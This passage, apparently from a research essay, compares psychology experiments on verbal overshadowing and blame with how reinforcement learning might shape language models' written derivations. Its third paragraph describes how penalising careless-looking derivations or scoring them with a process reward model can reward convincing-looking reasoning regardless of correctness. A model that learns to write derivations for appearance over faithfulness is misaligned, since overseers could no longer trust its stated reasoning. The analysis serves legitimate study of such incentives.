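The psychologists changed how people approached a task for a few minutes or, at most, months. The closest equivalent for a language model is often a change of prompt, such as asking for a derivation before the answer. Reinforcement learning changes the network itself, and each change carries over to the next attempt. If half of a model's attempts use an unnamed pattern, and each update reduces the odds of such an attempt by 1%, one update would make no visible difference, but after 500 the pattern would appear in fewer than 1% of attempts. The small effects in people are therefore weak evidence of how large the effect of long training could be.

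Long training could also harm tacit skill less than these experiments did. The witnesses described one face once, so they had no chance to learn to describe it without confusing themselves. A model gets many attempts, and if accuracy counts towards its reward, it can learn to write a derivation without making its answer less accurate. The people who judged bugs had some practice of this kind, and their accuracy did not clearly fall.

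Blame carries over less directly to a model, which has no career to protect. A developer could still recreate the manager's incentives by reading derivations only after failures and penalising those that looked careless. A process reward model that scores every solution creates a different incentive, because it rewards a convincing derivation when the answer is right as well as when it is wrong.

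People are also harder to test afterwards than models are. A witness can see a lineup for the first time only once, so researchers can't compare how the same witness does with and without describing the robber first. Researchers with access to a model's parameters can run identical copies of it under both conditions.
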